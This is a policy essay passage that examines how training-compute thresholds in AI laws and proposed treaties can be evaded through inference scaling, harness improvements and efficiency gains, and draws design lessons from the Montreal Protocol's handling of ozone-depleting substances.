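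The closest recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is much weaker. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed it in September 2026. It says that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord does not legally compel the companies to change their behaviour.

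Some newer proposals would measure something other than training compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests setting thresholds for when AI systems that automate AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

### More capability from less training

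A newer model can be more capable than an earlier one despite using less training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that post-training can add considerable capability for far less compute than pre-training. The EU, California and the MIRI team's draft all count post-training compute, so developers who rely on it do not escape the count. But a total in FLOP gives every operation the same weight, however much capability it adds. If developers move compute to the stage where it adds more, a model can improve while its total falls. The MIRI team's draft partly allows for this by setting a lower limit on post-training.

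Performance and cost are enough to explain OpenAI's choice, and there is no evidence that a legal threshold influenced it. California's governor signed SB 53 after GPT-5 had come out, and a company that crosses the EU's threshold takes on duties but can still release its model. Companies also had commercial reasons, apart from any law, to develop the other methods described below. These methods show what a developer could do under a cap, but they don't help much in estimating how many developers would do it. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would give companies a much stronger reason to look for other routes than any current law does.

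### More compute on each task

A developer can also leave the model alone and let it work for longer. It can write out more steps of reasoning before it answers, or try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

Chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help most when someone can easily check the answers, as with computer code or a formal proof. Otherwise the user has 50 answers and no easy way to tell which are right. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

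For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test on a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. The numbers are small, and the additional attempts may have differed in more than the amount of compute, but solving five problems did not require a larger training run than solving two.

The additional compute can be tiny compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an attempt of a million tokens by a 100-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A thousand such attempts take 2 × 10²⁰, or 0.002 per cent of a 10²⁵ training run. Adding this to the training compute would hardly change the total, even if the model could not have solved the problem without those attempts.

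Adding up inference compute for all users has the opposite problem, because the total mostly reflects how many people use the model. For a widely used model, that total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A popular chatbot that answers simple questions could use far more inference compute than a stronger model working on a few dangerous tasks.

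Scher and colleagues left inference out because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because they thought it much easier to verify that nobody was training a new model than that nobody was using an old one for something dangerous. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by allowing only slow cables.

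Their argument depended on existing models being too weak to do much harm through inference. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that current models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The assumption that models are too weak looks less secure now. In 2026, Fist and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, although they were less sure how much this would accelerate AI capabilities.

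### Better software around the same model

A model usually works inside a harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Programmers can improve a harness without changing the model's parameters, so none of the table's texts that set a definite rule would count the improvement as training.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The second used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model had in view as it worked.

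ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is also useful to a regulator because it is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model. The two results don't show how much of the difference comes from better software and how much from any additional inference compute. A harness that helps this much on one test may also help much less on others.

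A regulator who relied on training compute, or on a test with the standard harness, would have underestimated what the same model could do with a different harness. This is a flaw in the threshold even though training had probably already produced some of the ability that harness brought out.

### Cheaper training

The last route is that the count goes out of date, because developers keep finding better training methods, data and model designs and so need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual reduction in the compute required. The two figures may rest partly on the same studies, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation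 than it seems.

The table applies both rates to a model that initially takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the ban threshold in the MIRI team's draft.

| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency doubles every nine months | Compute needed if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

On either estimate, after five years a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10²² FLOP, too little to require any approval under the draft. To keep covering the same capability, the thresholds would have to fall by a factor of about 100 to 240 over that time.

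Progress may not be so steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another advance of that size could come with little warning. They also worry that future methods could make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, which would weaken the link between training compute and capability even faster.

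Research into more efficient training uses compute too, but the EU's guidelines don't count it toward a model's total if it improves the model only through what the researchers learned. Companies can therefore use large amounts of uncounted compute on experiments that lower the count for every later model. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant to slow this process by restricting research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced general-purpose AI. They acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think that a limit on compute would not remain effective without them.

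If the restrictions failed, monitoring chips would also become much harder. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a banned training run impractical. After five years of progress at the rates in the table, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in three to seven days.

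## What the ozone case suggests for the design of an AI treaty

Several writers have cited the Montreal Protocol as a model for governing AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes an international institution to control the most advanced AI development and names the Protocol as a precedent. It describes a worldwide shift from CFCs to "safer HFC technology". This omits the decades in which HCFCs were widely used in place of CFCs. The parties later had to limit HFCs too, because they warm the climate.

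alexbaxter1, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more direct comparison. The post argues that a treaty needs something tangible to monitor. In the 1980s that was CFC production, and today's equivalent is the concentrated supply chain for AI chips. A treaty modelled on Montreal would therefore set a verifiable ceiling on training runs. But a treaty that monitored CFC production was also one that left methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride uncounted.

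*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It warns that AI develops faster, involves a wider range of actors, and affects competition more immediately.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows from the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty that preceded the Protocol. The Convention committed its parties to research and left binding limits for later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that approach and would limit training compute from the start, leaving a new organisation to settle only the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

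The five design lessons below are further inferences from the ozone history and should not be attributed to these authors.

### Require reports on methods the treaty does not yet limit

In 1990 the parties required reports on HCFCs before setting any cap, which they had not done for methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride. An AI treaty that limited training compute could likewise require reports on the methods it did not limit. Developers would report how much inference compute their systems use on the hardest tasks, how much compute they use for synthetic data, and which other models they distill from.

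The last item would help with a loophole described in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). A developer could train a model above a legal threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A regulator who checked only released models would find none above the threshold.

Reporting under an AI treaty could give away technical information, which was not a problem under the ozone treaty. Sales figures for methyl chloroform did not help anyone else make the solvent. But if a company reports that a new technique has reduced its training compute by two-thirds, rivals learn that such a technique exists and is worth looking for. A confidential register would reduce this risk if governments trusted whoever ran it.

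The reports would also be harder to check, because customs officers can count drums of solvent, but a change to the software around a model leaves no comparable trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing inference by how ready the technology is, finds that technical work on verification and proposals for legal duties have developed largely separately. Early reports would therefore depend heavily on developers' honesty, but they would still give regulators a starting point, which the 1989 ozone panels lacked for the two solvents.

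### Weight training and inference in one count

An AI treaty could combine training and inference compute in one total, much as the Protocol uses ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs) to combine chemicals. Adding the two amounts without weighting them would achieve little, because the inference compute used on one task is usually tiny compared with training compute.

A better formula treats inference as multiplying the effect of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that is equivalent to:

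Effective compute = training compute × (inference used ÷ normal inference)^0.7

Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. If the company then gives the model 100 times the normal inference compute on each task, the model's effective compute is 10²⁴ × 100^0.7, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The exponent of 0.7 serves the same purpose as an ODP in the Protocol, but unlike an ODP, it depends on the user's task. The table applies invented exponents to the same model with the same hundredfold increase in inference.

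| Task | Invented exponent | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that a program can check | 0.9 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Reasoning through a problem in many steps | 0.7 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Making a judgement with no clear right answer | 0.2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The model is above the threshold for two of the tasks and below it for the third. A regulator could avoid choosing by applying the highest exponent to every model, but the treaty would then cover many models that pose little risk.

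Published estimates vary as well. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is normal for a model's size usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100 before performance levels off. The gains continue for longer in maths and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference cuts training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These figures imply exponents of about 0.7 to 1 for most abilities and 0.5 to 0.8 for maths and coding. Ord's 0.7 fits both ranges, but this is weak confirmation because both papers cite the same 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson.

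The two papers can also give different figures for the same model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10¹⁵ operations per request instead of 10¹¹. They call this a thousandfold increase, although it is ten thousandfold, and treat it as equivalent to 100 times more training, or 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord's rule, with the correct multiple, gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The exchange rate between training and inference changes whenever programmers find a better way to use inference. Ord reports that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, but that AI companies were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. A weight for inference that was accurate before such an advance would be too low afterwards. Scientists also revised ODPs, raising the figure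 for CFC-113 from 0.8 to 1.07 in four years, but they were correcting their estimate of a physical ratio that solvent users could not change. The nearest parallel in the ozone case is n-propyl bromide, whose ODP depends on where a factory releases it.

Weights may work better for methods that developers use while building a model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold ten times lower for models that learn from another model, because such methods can cut training compute by up to about tenfold. They also consider model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. In experiments, this saved 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, so they suggest lowering the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁴, or more cautiously to 2 × 10²⁴. A regulator could apply these weights once, without knowing how customers would later use the model. But the estimated savings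 come from experiments that weren't designed for setting weights, so the weights would need regular revision.

### Let a technical body extend the list quickly

The London adjustments of 1990 took effect in eight months, while the amendment that added new chemicals took 25 months. An AI treaty could make additions faster by covering all computation used to make AI systems more capable and listing the methods that count in a technical annex. An expert body could then add a method within weeks, unless the parties voted against it. This would give experts more power than they had under the Protocol, where they advised the governments that made the decisions.

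Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to revise the threshold itself quickly. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. The ozone case suggests that a treaty needs an equally fast way to change what counts towards the threshold.

The need for speed depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. Three estimates from 2026 have horizons doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gives 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead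 give 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI company Anthropic gives roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the average doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

The table shows how much horizons would grow during the delays in the ozone case, using this formula:

Growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

| Interval in the ozone case | Months | Growth with a 4-month doubling time | Growth with a 7-month doubling time |
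|---|---|---|---|
| London decision to adjustments in force | 8 | 4 times | 2 times |
| London decision to amendment in force | 25 | 76 times | 12 times |
| Signature in Montreal to London decision | 33 | 300 times | 26 times |
| Signature in Montreal to amendment in force | 59 | 28,000 times | 340 times |

If AI systems could do one-hour tasks when governments signed a treaty, then at the faster rate they could do tasks that take a person about eight working weeks by the equivalent of the London decision. By the time the amendment took effect, they could do tasks that take a person 13 or 14 working years.

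These figures illustrate the delay and are not forecasts. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At the faster rate, a one-hour horizon would reach that limit in 16 months, less than halfway to the London decision. Regulators could not then use this test to tell whether the trend had continued. A system's danger also does not rise in proportion to its horizon. But even at the slower rate, horizons would grow twelvefold in the time governments took to ratify the amendment they had agreed.

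Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, later called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Governments began with limited cuts and accepted stricter ones as they gained confidence. They had time because atmospheric chlorine was rising slowly. AI may not leave as much time, so Finke puts the compute limit in force immediately, but accepts that AI would keep improving under it through better data and algorithms. A five-year term is about as long as the delay in the last row of the table.

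Governments may refuse to give a technical body this much power. Montreal's slower procedure protected states from limits on industries they had never agreed to control, and Finke expects states to care more about sovereignty than about how easily others can verify compliance. As a compromise, the body's additions could take effect at once but lapse after six months unless the parties confirmed them. The body could then act quickly against a new method, and governments would still make the final decision.

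### Give exemptions a cap and an end date from the start

The parties accepted HCFCs as temporary substitutes in 1990 but did not cap them until 1996, even in developed countries. The baseline first planned for developing countries was also so late that it would have rewarded countries for increasing their use.

Under an AI treaty, companies would probably substitute heavier use of existing models, which the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unlimited. The treaty could cap the inference compute that the strongest permitted models use on any one task. It could also end the exemption for inference on a set date unless the parties renewed it. If the cap were based on past use, the baseline should be a year before negotiations began, so that no company could gain by increasing its use before the treaty took effect.

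An end date worked for HCFCs partly because manufacturers could expect to have something else to sell by then. There may be no safer product that offers the same benefits as a general-purpose AI model. A deadline for withdrawing existing AI from businesses and hospitals would make governments less willing to sign, and they might keep renewing the exemption. Scher and colleagues also warn that controls on inference would require more invasive measures than controls on training. A cap on the heaviest uses would avoid some of these problems because it would not affect most customers, but inspectors would still need a way to tell one large task from many small ones.

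### Test what AI systems can do as well as counting compute

Atmospheric measurements have repeatedly revealed problems that governments' reports missed, including unexplained emissions of carbon tetrachloride and HFC-23. Regular tests of AI capability could serve a similar purpose. If the strongest systems kept improving while their training compute stayed the same, regulators would know that developers were relying on something the treaty did not count, even before they knew what it was. Testers would need to use good harnesses and plenty of inference compute, or they would miss the same gains that a count of training compute misses.

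Ozone-depleting gases are much easier to monitor than AI models. Winds mix long-lived gases around the world, so a few stations can detect emissions that no government has reported. But a company can keep its best model on its own servers, where outside testers cannot examine it unless the treaty gives them access.

The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still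 be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Such a trial would take far longer than a standard test, so it would suit occasional decisions better than routine monitoring. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe, though this still requires agreement on what counts as evidence.

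### Where the comparison with ozone fails

The atmosphere removes most methyl chloroform within a decade, so the parties could undo much of the damage from leaving it out of the early Protocol. An AI model's parameters do not decay, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. A better harness can then make that copy more capable than it was on release. If the parties to an AI treaty added a missing method to its controls after five years, they could not recall the models built in the meantime.

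Ord gives two reasons why old copies may matter less over time. The value of having a model as strong as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, falls by about a factor of four each year because training an equivalent gets cheaper. If strong performance also requires a lot of inference, whoever holds the copy still has to pay for it. Both effects reduce the advantage of owning a copy, but not the harm it could do. A model that can help someone carry out an attack today will still be able to do so in ten years unless defences improve.

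HCFCs also did much less damage per kilogram than the CFCs they replaced, so switching to them brought a large benefit even when the treaty didn't count them. Replacing training compute with inference may bring no such benefit. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer could cut training compute by 99 per cent and make up for it with more inference, so the amount counted under the treaty would fall sharply while the system remained just as capable. That is closer to replacing CFC-113 with carbon tetrachloride than with an HCFC, although the extra inference needed for each task would limit how widely people could use the system.

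The routes to AI capability are also much harder to list than ozone-depleting chemicals. All the substances the Protocol lists for destroying ozone carry chlorine or bromine to the stratosphere, so chemists could identify a harmful family before anyone had made every member of it. The London Amendment listed ten more CFCs while most were still little used. AI capability has no such common ingredient. Pistillo and Villalobos analyse four kinds of loophole and name several other techniques they did not examine, and developers can invent more.

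Chips are the closest thing to a common ingredient, since every route to more capable AI needs some computation. This supports monitoring chips as well as training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose. But a better harness may need very little additional computation, so even a complete register of chips would miss some gains. The ozone list also has gaps, since it still omits n-propyl bromide and dichloromethane. Their combined effect is small compared with that of the listed gases, but there is no guarantee that the effect of an unlisted AI method would be as small.

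Finally, ozone loss depends on total emissions, so a country that slightly exceeded its limit did slightly more damage. Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and argue that nobody can be allowed to build even one. Under a national total like the Protocol's, a country could stay within its limit and still complete one catastrophic training run. Their draft limits each run instead. Totals would be more useful for risks that grow with the number of users, such as routine cybercrime.

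### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, because they do not claim that compute measures danger precisely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, for example, treats a threshold as a first filter and calls for a procedure to update it. A filter only has to pick out most of the models worth examining and spare everyone else the expense. ODP had to be more accurate than that, because the Protocol used it to set the limits.

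This reply works well for the EU's law, which requires companies to assess risks and lets officials designate models below the threshold. It works less well for a treaty that bans training above a certain amount, since the ban applies without anyone first examining the model more closely. Even a threshold used only as a filter fails if it misses dangerous models. Ord thinks this may already have happened with OpenAI's deep research system, released in early 2025, which may have outperformed a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while remaining below that threshold. As one remedy, Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of inference. That would catch more of the right models, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify.

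Ord sees a deeper problem with adding inference to the count. Current thresholds identify potentially dangerous models, but a count that included inference would depend on how someone used the model. A regulator could check a model before release but could not check every later use in advance.

Pistillo and Villalobos are more optimistic about repairing thresholds, because avoiding the rules through inference makes every request cost more and so may be uneconomic. The added cost should discourage a company with millions of customers, but it would do much less to deter a government or criminal group that needed the model for only a few important tasks. Ord expects the problem to appear first in cases of this second kind.

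Finke also defends compute limits on the grounds that the alternatives have serious problems too. A treaty that banned specific abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help or carry out advanced cyberattacks, would not need a proxy, but nobody has defined such abilities precisely enough to stop developers from evading the ban. Inspectors can at least verify compliance with a compute limit. *Beyond Training* finds a similar position emerging in the research literature, that training compute is a useful first screen but is insufficient without rules for inference.

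Another option is to regulate developers instead of models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and cover all its work, including unreleased models, harnesses and experiments with inference. The company would still be covered if it moved compute from training to another stage. The number of companies would be manageable, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴.

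This approach also has gaps. A company could split its research among several firms, and a small group could build something dangerous from a published model without spending much. Government laboratories might fall outside a definition written for companies, so a treaty would have to name them. Regulators could still use training compute to decide which developers to examine first, including those that spend too little to meet the main test.
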